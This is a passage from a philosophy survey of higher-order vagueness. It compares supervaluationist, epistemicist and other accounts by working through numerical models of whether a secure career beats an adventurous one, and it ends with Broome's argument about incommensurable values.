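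Fara points out that we can avoid any particular contradiction by adding more cases to the series, because deriving a contradiction from the longer series takes more gap principles. This does not help anyone who accepts the gap principles for every n, since they already accept the extra ones. Bolton adds that some series cannot be made finer. "Small natural number under 1,000" is vague, but there are no more whole numbers to insert between 0 and 999. The same is true of salaries paid in whole pennies.

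The contradiction shows that the gap principles and the two premises cannot all be true, but not that any gap principle is false. If one were false, there would be a sharp line at that order, with a definite case right next to a definite non-case. But a supervaluationist can say that a gap principle is neither true nor false. Inferring that a claim is false because it leads to a contradiction requires reductio, which is unreliable once a proof has used D-introduction. For example, "C(7) is better but not definitely better" leads to a contradiction by D-introduction, yet it is not false if C(7) is borderline, because it is true on some admissible sharpenings.

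### Three kinds of validity

Whether D-introduction is a good rule depends on what makes an argument valid. A valid argument preserves truth, but "truth" could mean more than one thing in a model with several sharpenings. The following model has three weights and the fixed margin of 0.1 from the previous section.

| Weight on income | Weights admissible from it | C(10) better than S? | C(10) definitely better than S? |
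|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4 | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | yes | no |
| 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3 | no | no |

An argument is *locally valid* if its conclusion is true on every sharpening where its premises are true. D-introduction is not locally valid, because at a weight of 0.4, C(10) is better but not definitely better.

An argument is *globally valid* if, in every model where the premises are true on every sharpening, the conclusion is too. D-introduction is globally valid because a sentence that is true on every sharpening is true on all those admissible from any given one, so it remains true on every sharpening when "definitely" is added. The model above is not a counterexample, since C(10) is not better at 0.3.

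An argument is *regionally valid* if, for every sharpening, whenever the premises are true on all the sharpenings admissible from it, so is the conclusion. From 0.5, the admissible weights are 0.5 and 0.4, and C(10) is better on both. But C(10) is not definitely better on 0.4, because 0.3 is admissible from 0.4 and C(10) is not better on 0.3. So D-introduction is not regionally valid.

Cobreros argues that supervaluationists should adopt regional validity. Local truth does not allow sentences that are neither true nor false, because every sentence is one or the other on any single sharpening. Global truth allows such sentences, but it does not allow borderline cases of "true" or of "borderline", because whether a sentence is true on every sharpening in the model does not depend on which sharpening we start from. Regional truth allows both, since a sentence can be true from one starting sharpening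 and not from another.

Regional and global validity differ only if admissibility is not transitive. If it is transitive, D-introduction is regionally valid and Fara's proof works.

### How Cobreros keeps the gap principles

Cobreros gives a model with four cases and four sharpenings to show that the gap principles are consistent under regional validity. The following weights reproduce the model's pattern for the four careers. C(14) is better than S on all of these weights and C(4) is better than S on none, so both end cases are definite at every order.

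| Weight on income | Weights admissible from it | C(10) better than S? | C(7) better than S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35, 0.55 | no | no |
| 0.55 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.6 | yes | yes |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | yes | no |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | yes | yes |

Starting from 0.35, we need to check that the three gap principles used in Fara's proof are true at 0.35 and at 0.55.

- For "better", the relevant careers are C(7) and C(4). C(7) is not definitely better at 0.35, where it loses, or at 0.55, since it loses at 0.45. The principle therefore has nothing to rule out.
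- For "definitely better", they are C(10) and C(7). C(10) loses at 0.35, so only 0.55 matters. There C(10) is definitely definitely better, but C(7) is not definitely short of being definitely better, because it is definitely better at 0.6.
- For "definitely definitely better", they are C(14) and C(10). The weight 0.55 is admissible from both 0.35 and 0.55, and at 0.55 C(10) is definitely definitely better. So it is not definitely short of that status at either weight.

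All three principles and both premises are regionally true. Fara's proof breaks down at line 5. At 0.35, C(7) is not definitely better, but it is not true that C(7) is definitely not definitely better, because C(7) is definitely better at 0.55.

In Fara's illustration, the right hand no longer has to move every time. A career can be a borderline case without being a definite borderline case, so the same career can show that there is no sharp line at two different orders. Cobreros finds this realistic, because people often have trouble agreeing on a clear example of a borderline case. The model itself shows only that the principles are consistent. It is less realistic, since 0.55 is admissible from 0.35 but the closer value 0.45 is not.

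Regional validity does not restore classical logic. With global validity, supervaluationists lose several rules wherever "definitely" is involved: conditional proof, reductio, proof by cases, and contraposition (from "B follows from A" to "not A follows from not B"). *Meta-inferences and Supervaluationism* (Incurvati and Schlöder 2021) points out that regional validity loses them too. For example, if C(7) is borderline, then either it is better but not definitely better, or it is not better but not definitely not better. Each alternative leads to a contradiction when asserted on its own, so classical proof by cases would let us conclude that C(7) is not borderline. The supervaluationist must reject this inference under either kind of validity, and Cobreros must also do without D-introduction.

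Incurvati and Schlöder consider this a serious drawback. They argue that anyone willing to assert that a career is better should be willing to assert that it is definitely better. Cobreros replies that "A" and "not definitely A" still cannot be true together, and that people mistake this for D-introduction because they misuse reductio. Incurvati and Schlöder want evidence that ordinary speakers make this mistake. They also argue that making room for vagueness about truth requires only that "definitely" depend on the starting point, and that validity can still be global.

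### Zardini's paradox

Zardini (2008), in *Living on the Slippery Slope*, derives a contradiction without D-introduction. Besides ordinary logic, the proof needs only two principles about "definitely". *Factivity* means that whatever is definitely true is true. *Closure* means that a valid argument stays valid when "definitely" is put in front of every premise and the conclusion. Both principles hold in every model discussed so far, whichever kind of validity we choose.

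In return, Zardini makes stronger assumptions about the series. The end cases must be definite at every order, and the gap principles must be definite too. For the four careers, a few orders are enough. Suppose that C(14) is definitely definitely definitely better than S, and that C(4) is definitely definitely definitely not better. Suppose also that the gap principle for "better" is definitely definitely true, that the one for "definitely better" is definitely true, and that the one for "definitely definitely better" is true. The argument is then:

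1. "D not B(4)" and the gap principle for "better" together imply "not DB(7)". By closure, we can put two more occurrences of "definitely" in front of each of these. We have assumed both premises in that form, so "DD not DB(7)" is true.
2. "D not DB(7)" and the gap principle for "definitely better" together imply "not DDB(10)". By closure, we can put one "definitely" in front of each, so "D not DDB(10)" is true.
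3. "D not DDB(10)" and the gap principle for "definitely definitely better" together imply "not DDDB(14)", which contradicts the assumption about C(14).

Fara's proof added each "definitely" along the way, whereas Zardini's starts with all of them. Zardini says the argument also applies to Cobreros, and we can see where in the four-weight model. At 0.6, C(7) is definitely better and C(4) is definitely not better, so the gap principle for "better" is false there. The weight 0.6 is not admissible from 0.35, but we can reach it in two steps. So from 0.35 the gap principle is definitely true but not definitely definitely true. Cobreros can say there is no sharp line but cannot say that this is definite at every order.

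Zardini argues for each of the assumptions about the series. We can compare a man with no hair with the men over whom we hesitate, and recognise that he is not a hard case of baldness. This makes us as confident that he is definitely bald as we were that he is bald. We can then compare him with the hard cases of "definitely bald", become equally confident that he is definitely definitely bald, and so on. As for the gap principles, our inability to find the line seems to have the same source at every order, and definitely so. Zardini also notes that the assumptions need not hold at every order. A finite series needs only finitely many occurrences of "definitely", as the four careers show.

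The models in the previous section avoid the contradiction in different ways. With a fixed margin of 0.1, if neighbouring careers differ by at most half a point of income, every gap principle is true on every weight and so is definite at every order. But C(14) is not definite at every order, because even "definitely definitely definitely better" requires an income score above 22. This option suits Dorr, who holds that no sentence is definite at every order.

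With the shrinking margins, C(14) and C(4) are definite at every order, but the gap principles are not. We reach a weight of about 0.3016 after seven steps down from 0.5. Every weight admissible from there ranks C(14) above S and C(13.5) below it, so the gap principle for "better" is false at that weight.

Even if we keep all of Zardini's other assumptions, then, it follows only that some gap principle is not definite enough. This means we can reach a sharpening with a sharp line. It does not follow that the sharpening where we began has one, or that the set of weights admissible from there has a precise boundary.

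Some theories of vagueness reject reductio, which Zardini's proof uses at each stage, so Zardini gives a second version with a weaker rule. Under this rule, if A leads to a contradiction, we can conclude only that A is not definitely true. The contradiction still follows, but the proof needs more occurrences of "definitely". For a series that runs from no hairs to a million, the first version leads to the conclusion that a man with no hair is not bald at order 1,000,001, and the second to the conclusion that he is not bald at order 3,000,001.

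Zardini's own solution drops the assumption that we can always chain valid arguments together. Each step of the proof is valid on its own, but the conclusion need not follow from the original premises. This also blocks the ordinary paradox of the heap, so Zardini can accept the principle that one hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald. Supervaluationists reject that principle, and introduced borderline cases partly to avoid needing it.

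### Rejecting the gap principles without denying them

Incurvati and Schlöder keep D-introduction and global validity, and give up the gap principles. In their view, supervaluationists should reject these principles, which only means refraining from believing them, without denying them, which would mean asserting that they are false. If the gap principle for "better" were false, some definitely better career would come right before one that is definitely not better, and there would be no borderline careers.

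Incurvati and Schlöder replace them with the principle that it is never correct to assert, of two particular neighbouring careers, that one is definitely better than S and the next is definitely not better. They think this is enough to explain why the series seems to have no sharp line, and they apply the same treatment at every order.

They accept the first three lines of the four-career proof but not line 4, which needs the gap principle for "better". In place of that principle they allow a one-way rule, by which someone who has asserted that C(7) is definitely better may infer that C(4) is not definitely not better. The proof needs the contrapositive, from "C(4) is definitely not better" to "C(7) is not definitely better", but contraposition fails when validity is global.

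With Cobreros's four weights, the gap principle for "better" is regionally true from 0.35, because 0.6 is not admissible from there. But on global validity all four weights count, so the principle is not true. It is not false either, because it holds at 0.35 and 0.55.

However, at 0.6 no career is borderline. If all four weights count, "some career is borderline" is not true either, and Incurvati and Schlöder want to assert that sentence. This is a general difficulty for them. Zardini showed that the existence of a borderline case implies the gap principle. The argument, given earlier, is that without the principle there would be no room for a borderline case. It uses reductio but not D-introduction, so Incurvati and Schlöder's restrictions on reductio do not block it.

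They block it by weakening the logic of "definitely". In their models, which sharpenings count as admissible can vary from one sentence to another, even from the same starting point. "Definitely" then no longer obeys the principle that B is definite whenever "if A then B" and A are both definite. A person may still infer "definitely B" after asserting both premises, but may not always do so within a supposition. A career can also be definitely better under one name and borderline under another. The argument from borderline cases to the gap principle therefore fails, because it has to swap one name for another after "definitely".

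Incurvati and Schlöder defend this by saying that we can apply different standards to the same thing under different names. We may apply one standard of "definitely tall" to Jeremy Lin as "that person" and another to him as "that basketball player". This seems reasonable for "tall", but harder to accept in the careers example. Both names could pick out the same job, with the same salary and amount of adventure, and we could compare it with S by the same standards throughout. Their logic still allows the job, on some sharpenings, to be definitely better than S under only one of the names. They reply that supervaluationists never have to assert that such a case exists, because they never assert that the series has a definite threshold. The repair is consistent, but it makes definiteness depend on how we describe the options as well as on what they are like.

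### When every order has the same borderline cases

The proofs so far all depend on gap principles, but Bolton derives a contradiction from claims about borderline cases alone. Bolton assumes that the series has at least one borderline case at every order, and that no two orders have the same borderline cases. Each career is either in a group or out of it, so four careers can form only 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty groups. At least two of the first 16 orders must therefore have the same borderline cases, which contradicts the second assumption. A series of n cases has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, so a longer series can delay the repetition but not prevent it.

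Bobzien accepts the conclusion that the borderline cases are the same, and extends it to every order. On this view, every borderline case is also a borderline case of being borderline, and every case that is not borderline is definitely not borderline. Bolton calls the view columnar because a diagram of the series has three columns. The careers in each column have the same status at every order: definitely better, borderline, or definitely not better.

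On this view, the gap principle for "definitely better" can be true even where the columns meet. Suppose C(14) is definitely better and C(10) is borderline. Then C(10) is not definitely better. But it is also borderline whether C(10) is borderline, so C(10) is not *definitely* not definitely better. Zardini's argument fails because the gap principles are not all definite.

A drawback of this view is that it allows no clear borderline cases. Bobzien infers that it can never be clear that a word has borderline cases, and therefore never clear that it is vague. Bolton regards the view as poorly motivated and argues that Bobzien's version of it is inconsistent. The view also leaves the edges of the columns unexplained for someone who wants to know which weights are admissible. "Definitely better" applies to one column of careers and not to the next, even though nobody can definitely say where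 the change occurs.

### Fine's impossibility theorem

Fine's 2008 theorem concerns any set of claims a theorist might make about a series. As Bolton presents it, Fine starts from two requirements. A theory of vagueness should be compatible with the plain facts at the ends of the series, such as that C(14) is better than S and C(4) is not. It should also be incompatible with every *sharp response* to the series. A sharp response gives each career a status, such as "definitely better" or "borderline", so that at least two careers differ in status and any two different statuses exclude each other. Fine proves that no theory can meet both requirements.

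The proof gives a procedure for constructing a sharp response. It treats anyone who accepts a claim as also accepting that the claim is definite at every order. Begin with the theory and the facts about the two ends, and then take the remaining careers one at a time:

1. If the claims accepted so far are compatible with the career's being better, add the claim that it is better.
2. If not, but they are compatible with its not being better, add the claim that it is not better.
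3. If they are compatible with neither, add nothing.

Suppose the theory contains only the claim that C(10) is borderline and the obvious principle that a higher salary makes a career better. We cannot add that C(10) is better, or that it is not better, because either addition would make its status definite and so not borderline. We also cannot add that C(7) is better, because C(10) would then be definitely better. But we can add that C(7) is not better. At every order, then, C(14) is better and C(7) and C(4) are not better, while C(10) has neither status. If the theory had also included the claim that C(7) is borderline, C(7) would have been in the middle group with C(10), and the response would still have been sharp.

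The method works for any theory that is compatible with the facts about the ends. A career enters the middle group only if "better" and "not better" each lead to a contradiction. By reductio, the theory then implies that the career is neither better at every order nor not better at every order. The three statuses exclude one another, so they form a sharp response that is compatible with the theory.

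Like Zardini, Fine assumes factivity, closure and reductio. Fine's original proof also uses a rule for chaining arguments together, but Bolton shows that the proof works without it, so giving up chaining, as Zardini does, is not enough to avoid the result. Bolton could not remove reductio, and concludes that the theorem may show only that anyone who wants to make sense of vagueness has to abandon reductio.

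The theorem is a problem for theorists who want to assert that no sharp classification of the careers is correct. If they accept Fine's assumptions, nothing they say about "definitely" will rule out every sharp classification. The theorem does not imply that the careers have a sharp boundary, because a theory can be compatible with a sharp response without implying that the response is correct.

Fine has since dropped "definitely" and proposed a new logic, in which indeterminacy belongs to a series as a whole. We cannot deny that a particular career is either better than S or not, but we can deny that this holds of every career in the series. This logic rules out all sharp responses. However, a new version of the impossibility result follows if we add to the language a negation that satisfies reductio.

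## Leaving "admissible" vague, accepting an unknown boundary, or denying the problem

The repairs described so far change the logic of "definitely", but they do not settle which weights are admissible. Some supervaluationists think "admissible" is also vague, but that they can still use it to state their theory. Epistemicists think "better" has an exact boundary that nobody can find. Other philosophers deny that higher-order vagueness exists, or think it is too limited to do much harm.

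### A theory stated in vague words

Fine noticed that his layered model of weights, ranges and sets of ranges, which seems to describe vagueness about admissibility, also brings back a precise notion of truth. A sentence is absolutely true if it is true on all the admissible boundaries, where a boundary is one complete choice of weight, range and higher layers. Suppose the admissible ranges all end at 0.6 and begin somewhere between 0.38 and 0.42, and the higher layers bring in no other weights. Then "C(t) is better than S" is absolutely true only if C(t) is better on every weight from 0.38 to 0.6, which holds for C(10.2) but not for C(10.1). Any career that was in doubt now counts as a clear borderline case.

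The only alternative Fine saw was that the set of admissible sharpenings is itself vague. What a language means would then be "an intrinsically vague fact". Fine counted this among the puzzles that are hard to answer convincingly.

He also doubted that a precise top layer would let us do without vague language. To replace each vague sentence with a precise one, we would have to put enough occurrences of "definitely" in front of it. We may not know how many are enough, and our intuitions about "definitely" fail after two or three. The replacements would also lose the logical relations between vague sentences. For example, "C(7) is better than S, or S is better, or they are equal" would no longer be true if one of its parts had to hold definitely.

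In *Theories of Vagueness* (2000), Rosanna Keefe defends leaving "admissible" vague. She responds to an objection, quoted in Weatherson's *Review of “Theories of Vagueness”* (2003), that any sentence either is true on every admissible sharpening or is not, so there must be a sharp line between the true sentences and the rest. Keefe replies that this wrongly assumes a precise and unique set of admissible sharpenings. She treats "admissible" like any other vague word, by considering the different ways of making it precise.

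For example, C(9.2) is definitely better than S on some ways of sharpening "admissible" but not on others. The sentence "Either C(9.2) is definitely better than S or it is not" is true on all of them, although neither half is true on all of them. The truth of the sentence therefore does not imply that there is a sharp line, just as the truth of "Jim is old or Jim is not old" does not imply that Jim is a clear case.

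Weatherson objects that however we sharpen "admissible", exactly one set of sharpenings fits the word, so by Keefe's own standard it is true that there is a unique set of admissible sharpenings. A supervaluationist can accept this and deny only that any particular set is definitely the right one. Supervaluationists say the same about the salary at which the secure career overtakes S, and anyone who found that hard to believe will find this no easier to believe.

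Weatherson also accuses Keefe of confusing the use of a word with talk about it. Supervaluationists hold that a sentence is true if it is true on all the sharpenings that *are* admissible, not on those that satisfy the word "admissible". Weatherson concludes that the vagueness of the word is irrelevant. But supervaluationists have to use the word to state their theory. A teacher who asks the tall children to stand at the back is talking about children, not about the word "tall", but the request is still vague.

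Whether a set of sharpenings can be vague also depends on how sharpenings relate to the language. Varzi distinguishes two views. On the first, a vague language is a cluster of precise ones, so if the cluster has no exact membership, it is unclear what language we are speaking. On the second, the vague language comes first, and sharpenings are ways of making it more precise. The second view suits Keefe's position more, because the ordinary meaning of "better" can then explain why it is unclear which sharpenings respect that meaning.

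### Williamson's objection about truth

Supervaluationists give up a principle about truth that most people take for granted. According to this principle, which philosophers call disquotation, the sentence "C(7) is better than S" is true if and only if C(7) is better than S. Timothy Williamson argues that denying it is a mistake, and a set of University of Athens course notes, *Vagueness (Β)*, gives the argument step by step. For a borderline career such as C(7), it runs as follows:

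1. "C(7) is better than S" is neither true nor false.
2. A sentence is false if and only if its negation is true. So neither "C(7) is better than S" nor "C(7) is not better than S" is true.
3. By disquotation, "C(7) is better than S" is true if and only if C(7) is better than S, and its negation is true if and only if C(7) is not better than S.
4. Therefore C(7) is not better than S, and it is not the case that C(7) is not better than S. This is a contradiction.

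Supervaluationists accept every step except the third. Keefe argues that the usual defences of disquotation are circular, because they assume that every sentence is true or false. She adds that supervaluationists can keep something close to the principle, since we can validly infer "A is true" from A, and A from "A is true".

Williamson thinks that supervaluationists get too little in return for abandoning disquotation. In a passage quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Williamson, Vagueness*, he says that once the advantages of truth on every sharpening prove illusory, it is "overwhelmingly plausible" to equate ordinary truth with the property that obeys disquotation. Higher-order vagueness puts one of these advantages in doubt. Truth on every admissible sharpening was supposed to pick out the sentences that meaning and the facts settle. But Williamson (2018) points out in *Supervaluationism and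 good reasoning* that if what counts as admissible varies between sharpenings, truth must be relative to a sharpening. "C(10) is better than S" is true relative to some boundaries and not others, so the definition no longer gives a single answer to whether it is simply true, and supervaluationists have replaced the familiar notion of truth with one they cannot fully specify.

The usual reply is that a theory of vague words does not have to be precise. The Athens notes contrast supervaluationism with theories that give sentences degrees of truth. Defenders of degree theories think that vague words do not obey classical logic, but they use classical logic to study those words, so it is awkward for them if their own terms are vague. Supervaluationists think that vague words do obey classical logic, so they can keep using it when "admissible" and "true" turn out to be vague.

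A definition can also be correct even if all its terms are vague. "An adolescent is someone who is no longer a child and not yet an adult" is correct, although "adolescent", "child" and "adult" all have borderline cases. Similarly, defining truth as truth on every admissible sharpening could be correct, with both sides of the definition vague in the same places.

This seems a good answer to the demand for precision, but it does less to explain admissibility. Williamson remarks that supervaluationists have said too little about what makes a sharpening compatible with how people use a word, and admitting that "admissible" is vague does not explain this.

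Some philosophers keep the sharpenings but change the account of truth. Williamson describes Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin's version, in which truth obeys disquotation and every sentence is either true or false. He thinks they have great difficulty distinguishing their view from epistemicism. *Vague so untrue* defends the opposite position, that vague sentences are not true at all.

### An exact boundary that nobody can find

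In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (1994), Wright compares the usual picture of a vague concept to a blurred shadow, with a real region of indeterminacy around its edge. Epistemicists think the edge is sharp but we don't know exactly where it is. Williamson holds in *Vagueness* (1994) that if we remove grains from a heap one at a time, the removal of one particular grain stops it from being a heap, although we cannot know which one.

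The argument for such a grain uses only classical logic. One grain of sand is not a heap, but ten thousand grains are. If adding a grain never turned a non-heap into a heap, ten thousand grains would not be a heap either. So there is some number of grains at which adding one more makes a heap. Supervaluationists also accept this conclusion, but epistemicists think one particular number is the right one and we don't know which.

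*Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* explains that, on Williamson's version, our use of the language fixes a single correct interpretation of every vague word. In the careers example, there would be one correct weight on income. If that weight is 0.47, the secure career becomes better than S when its income score passes about 7.64, whether or not anyone can tell.

The margin in the fixed-margin models comes from Williamson's explanation of our ignorance, that knowledge requires a margin for error. The exact boundary of "tall" depends on how a great many people, past and present, would be willing to use the word in various circumstances, so it could easily have been in a slightly different place. Suppose George is only just tall. Someone who says "George is tall" is right, but only by luck, because the same words could easily have been false. A belief that is true by luck is not knowledge.

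Suppose that small differences in usage could have moved the correct weight up or down by as much as 0.05. We can know that C(t) is better than S only if it is better on every weight from 0.42 to 0.52, which requires an income score above 8.9. We can know that it is not better only if its income score is 6.6 or less. Between these scores, there is a correct answer that we cannot know. The weights from 0.42 to 0.52 serve as the admissible set, but only one of them is the correct way of making "better" precise. Any of the others could easily have been correct if usage had been slightly different.

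Higher-order vagueness, on this account, is ignorance about the limits of our own knowledge. For example, C(8.5) is better than S at the correct weight of 0.47, but we cannot know that it is better, because it loses at 0.42. If the correct weight had been 0.52, the relevant weights would have run from 0.47 to 0.57. C(8.5) wins on all of these, so we could have known that it was better. Since the correct weight could easily have been 0.52, we cannot know that we are unable to know whether C(8.5) is better. In this model, the same is true of every borderline career. We can know that C(9.5) is better than S, but we cannot know that we can know this, because that would require a score above 10.5.

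Critics have questioned whether margins for error explain our ignorance. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that margins for error do not govern all inexact knowledge, because Williamson's argument fails when the quantity in question stays the same across the nearby possibilities. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant for most of their paper that vague words have sharp boundaries, but still find Williamson's account of why we cannot know where they are unsatisfactory. Keefe observes that people do not try to find the boundary or form beliefs about where it is. The impossibility of knowing does not explain this, since people often attempt impossible things, as Hobbes did when he tried to square the circle (an example Weatherson mentions).

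Even if these critics are right, there might still be an exact boundary. A more common complaint is that nothing in our use of words could create one. It is hard to see what people could have said or done about careers that made 0.47 the correct weight rather than 0.471. They disagree with one another, change their minds, and mostly never think about weights.

Epistemicists reply that the boundary depends on use in a way too complicated for us to work out, and that our failure to find the rule is no evidence that there is none. They can add that a word does not apply when usage supports neither applying it nor withholding it. However, this default does not determine which of two candidates is correct when usage supports both equally. If "Kilimanjaro" could refer to either of two slightly different masses of rock, neither is the default. The same seems true of two neighbouring weights.

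Keefe also makes the complaint about use, but Weatherson points out that supervaluationists cannot explain how words get their particular *imprecise* boundaries either. The careers example supports Weatherson, because an epistemicist needs our use of "better" to fix one exact weight, while a supervaluationist who thinks the admissible weights run from exactly 0.4 to exactly 0.6 needs it to fix two. The complaint therefore favours supervaluationism only if the admissible set is itself vague.

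### Wright's argument that higher-order vagueness is an illusion

Wright rejects what he calls the buffering view. On this view, a zone of borderline cases separates the clear cases of a vague word from the clear non-cases, further zones separate that zone from its neighbours, and so on without end. Wright argues that neither of the two observations that make the view attractive supports it.

One argument comes from Michael Dummett, who points out that there is no definite line between hills and mountains. We might introduce the word "eminence" for things that are neither definitely hills nor definitely mountains, but this would not remove the vagueness, because some things would be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences. Wright agrees that the new word would not make our language precise, but asks how we can be so sure of this when hardly anyone has tried the experiment.

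His explanation is that we have no settled concept for the new word to express. When we face a borderline case, we try to decide whether it is a hill or a mountain and cannot reach a stable view, which Wright calls "a drying of the springs of opinion". We do not recognise the case as a member of a third category, as applying "eminence" to just these cases would require.

Wright thinks the buffering view mistakenly treats every borderline region like purple, which is a separate colour between red and blue. Red and orange are a better comparison, because there is no third colour between them. Even when we can add a category, it may change the old ones. Wright imagines a child who knows the words "red" and "blue" but not "purple", and puts many reddish purple bricks in the red bin. Given a purple bin, the child will probably put those bricks there instead. "Red" then covers fewer bricks, and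 we have three words with ordinary vagueness instead of two with higher-order vagueness.

According to Wright, "This is a hill" is a judgement about the landscape, while "This is a borderline hill" is about us, and means roughly that people struggle to form an opinion or keep changing their minds. Wright concludes from this difference that it makes no sense to speak of a vague boundary between the hills and the borderline hills.

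The other observation is that some series seem to change without any break. Wright compares a row of colour patches that runs from red to orange with a row that runs from pearls through artificial pearls to plastic ones. Suppose our definition of "pearl" leaves open whether artificial pearls count. Both rows then contain borderline cases, but only the row of pearls changes abruptly. Borderline cases of borderline cases might seem to explain why the colours change smoothly.

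Wright replies that no vocabulary, even one with more orders of vagueness, can fully describe a seamless change in a finite series. Anyone who describes the whole change must at some point describe two stages in incompatible ways. The closest two such stages, say one called "red" and a later one called "orange", cannot be neighbours, or the change would be abrupt. The stage just after the red one must therefore have a description compatible with both "red" and "orange". If that stage is red, its description is incomplete, and if it is not red, there is a sharp boundary after all.

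Precise descriptions are enough if we ask only that neighbouring ones be compatible. Wright describes a boy's growth by saying that he is exactly 5 feet tall, then 5 feet give or take an inch, then exactly 5 feet 1 inch, and so on. Each description is precise, and no two neighbouring ones conflict.

One objection is that judgements about us can be vague too. It may be unclear how many people must hesitate over C(9.2), and for how long, before it counts as borderline. Wright could accept this and attribute the vagueness to words such as "hesitate", which describe people and not careers. Some contextualists, who think that the application of vague words shifts with the conversation, similarly accept that "borderline red" is vague but point out that it does not name a colour. Apparent higher-order vagueness is then the ordinary vagueness of a different expression.

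This does little to help supervaluationists. They need the meaning of "better" to determine which comparisons are definite, and a report of people's hesitation does not show which ones are. Wright's argument threatens their theory because the theory relies on the category of borderline cases that he rejects.

Raffman (1994), in *Vagueness without paradox*, also emphasises how we make judgements. Her example is a series of 50 coloured patches running from red to orange. Two neighbouring patches both look red when we judge them as a pair, but we can see them as different when we judge them singly. This would explain why we never find a boundary by comparing neighbours. It would also weaken the case for higher-order vagueness, since our failure to find a line at the edge of "definitely red" might have the same cause.

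### Soames on unsettled rules

Soames (2003), in *Higher-Order Vagueness for Partially Defined Predicates*, accepts higher-order vagueness but gives it a limited role. On his account, the rules for a vague word determine that it applies to some things and not to others, and leave the rest undefined. Speakers may extend the word to undefined cases as a conversation requires. If they agree to call a certain shade "blue", the word then also covers any shade they cannot tell apart from it. When we try to point to the resulting boundary, our judgement about the next shade moves it again, which makes us think there was no line.

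Soames calls a man *determinately* bald if the rules for "bald", together with the facts about his hair, imply that he is bald. This seems to leave no room for higher-order vagueness, because the rules either imply that he is bald or do not. Soames answers that it can be unsettled which rules belong to the language. He describes men whom most competent speakers would call bald, although a significant number would be unsure. A rule that counts these men as bald may be part of English, or it may only be a rule that speakers are free to adopt. If nothing settles which it is, we cannot justifiably say whether the men are determinately bald.

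A second "determinately" makes no difference, because it follows the same rules as the first. We can say that a man is determinately determinately bald exactly when we can say that he is determinately bald. So there is no endless hierarchy of the kind that Bolton and others discuss.

But Soames is left with a sharp line between the men whom the rules clearly require us to call bald and those for whom we cannot tell whether the rules require this or merely allow it. He does not find this embarrassing, because it is always correct to call the men on both sides bald. Competent speakers should be able to tell roughly where truth ends and falsehood begins, but there is no reason to expect them to notice this theoretical line.

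This makes Soames's line easier to accept than an epistemicist's, which divides truth from falsehood, but it does not explain what determines where his line falls. Soames admits that he cannot say how people's behaviour produces such fine distinctions, and he regards this as a problem for every theory of vagueness.

Bolton concludes, more sceptically, that no theory of what vague words mean can be strictly correct, although some may still be good. On this view, we could use a range of 0.4 to 0.6 where it helps, without supposing that its end points correspond to anything in the meaning of "better".

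### Is 0.39 an admissible weight?

The answer matters for C(9.7), which beats S on every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 but loses at 0.39.

If 0.39 is a borderline case of "admissible", a supervaluationist such as Keefe would say that "0.39 is admissible" is neither true nor false, but that "Either 0.39 is admissible or it is not" is still true. If the rest of the range is not in dispute, it is also neither true nor false that C(9.7) is definitely better than S. With Fine's precise top layer, C(9.7) is not absolutely better than S, because some of the admissible ranges include 0.39.

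Epistemicists think the question has a correct answer. If the correct weight is 0.47 and the margin is 0.05, the answer is no, because 0.39 is below 0.42. But we cannot know this, because the correct weight could easily have been 0.42, and 0.39 would then have been within the margin.

Wright would deny that the borderline weights form a category with a boundary we could look for. On his view, someone who calls 0.39 borderline is reporting that people cannot settle on an answer about it. If Raffman's account of colours carries over to weights, people's answers may also depend on whether they consider 0.39 alone or next to 0.40.

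On Soames's view, whether a weight of 0.39 is admissible depends on whether the rules for "better" leave a speaker free to use it. If it is unsettled whether the relevant rule belongs to the language, we should accept neither that the weight is admissible nor that it is not. Soames would still allow an exact line between the weights for which this is unsettled and the rest.

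## Whether incommensurable values can have vague boundaries

On the supervaluationist account, it is vague which career is better in the middle range of salaries. Raz and others think it is definite that, in this range, neither career is better and the two are not equal. They might add that the range has vague edges, since no exact salary seems to mark where it begins or ends. But Broome argued in 1997 that if it is definite that neither career is better across some range of salaries, that range must have perfectly sharp edges.

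### Why a hard zone cannot have vague edges

Broome takes a chain of options, each better than the next, and compares each with a fixed option outside the chain, which he calls the standard. Here the chain consists of the secure careers, C(t), and the standard is the adventurous career, S. The argument is about the careers in the middle of the chain.

At most one salary can make the secure career exactly as good as S, because any higher salary would make it better than S and any lower one would make it worse. So if neither career is better at several different salaries, the two are not equal at any of them. This is hard incommensurateness. In soft incommensurateness, it is only vague which career is better.

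Suppose there is a hard zone with a vague upper edge. C(9.2) lies at that edge, so it is unclear whether it is better than S or belongs to the zone. Broome needs one more premise, the collapsing principle: x is better than y whenever "y is better than x" is false and "x is better than y" is not. He intends the principle to hold for every comparative, including "redder" and "more impressive". The argument is then:

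1. It is false that S is better than C(9.2), because this is false of every career in the hard zone and every career above it.
2. Since C(9.2) lies at a vague edge, it is neither true nor false that C(9.2) is better than S.
3. It is therefore not false that C(9.2) is better than S. By step 1 and the collapsing principle, C(9.2) is better than S.
4. This contradicts step 2, so there are no borderline careers at the edge.

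The same argument works at the lower edge, with the roles of the two careers reversed.

Broome's only real argument for the principle is that the slightest asymmetry is enough to settle a comparison. Even a tiny tilt of a pair of scales shows which of two objects is heavier. He illustrates this with Canberra, where new suburbs are named after great Australians. Suppose it is false that Wye is a greater Australian than Exe, but not false that Exe is greater than Wye. Whoever names the next suburb need not hesitate, because it would be quite wrong to choose Wye. Broome concludes that Exe must be the greater Australian, since otherwise the choice would not be so obvious.

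But the choice could also be obvious because naming the suburb after Exe cannot be a mistake, while naming it after Wye might be. This is a good enough reason to choose Exe, even if it is not true that Exe is greater.

If the collapsing principle is true, anyone who believes in a hard zone must accept that a tiny pay cut can turn "this career is better than S" from true to false. Broome finds this implausible because nobody can detect where the change happens. Some hard orderings, such as Sen's dominance ordering, do have exact edges by definition.

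Broome considers someone who thinks that one social arrangement is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. He asks this person to imagine some good fortune that could go either to someone who would hardly benefit or to someone whom it would lift out of severe poverty. It would plainly be better if the second person received it, so we can sometimes weigh one person's good against another's. Broome argues that once we accept this, we must also accept that there are borderline cases, and therefore that "better" is vague.

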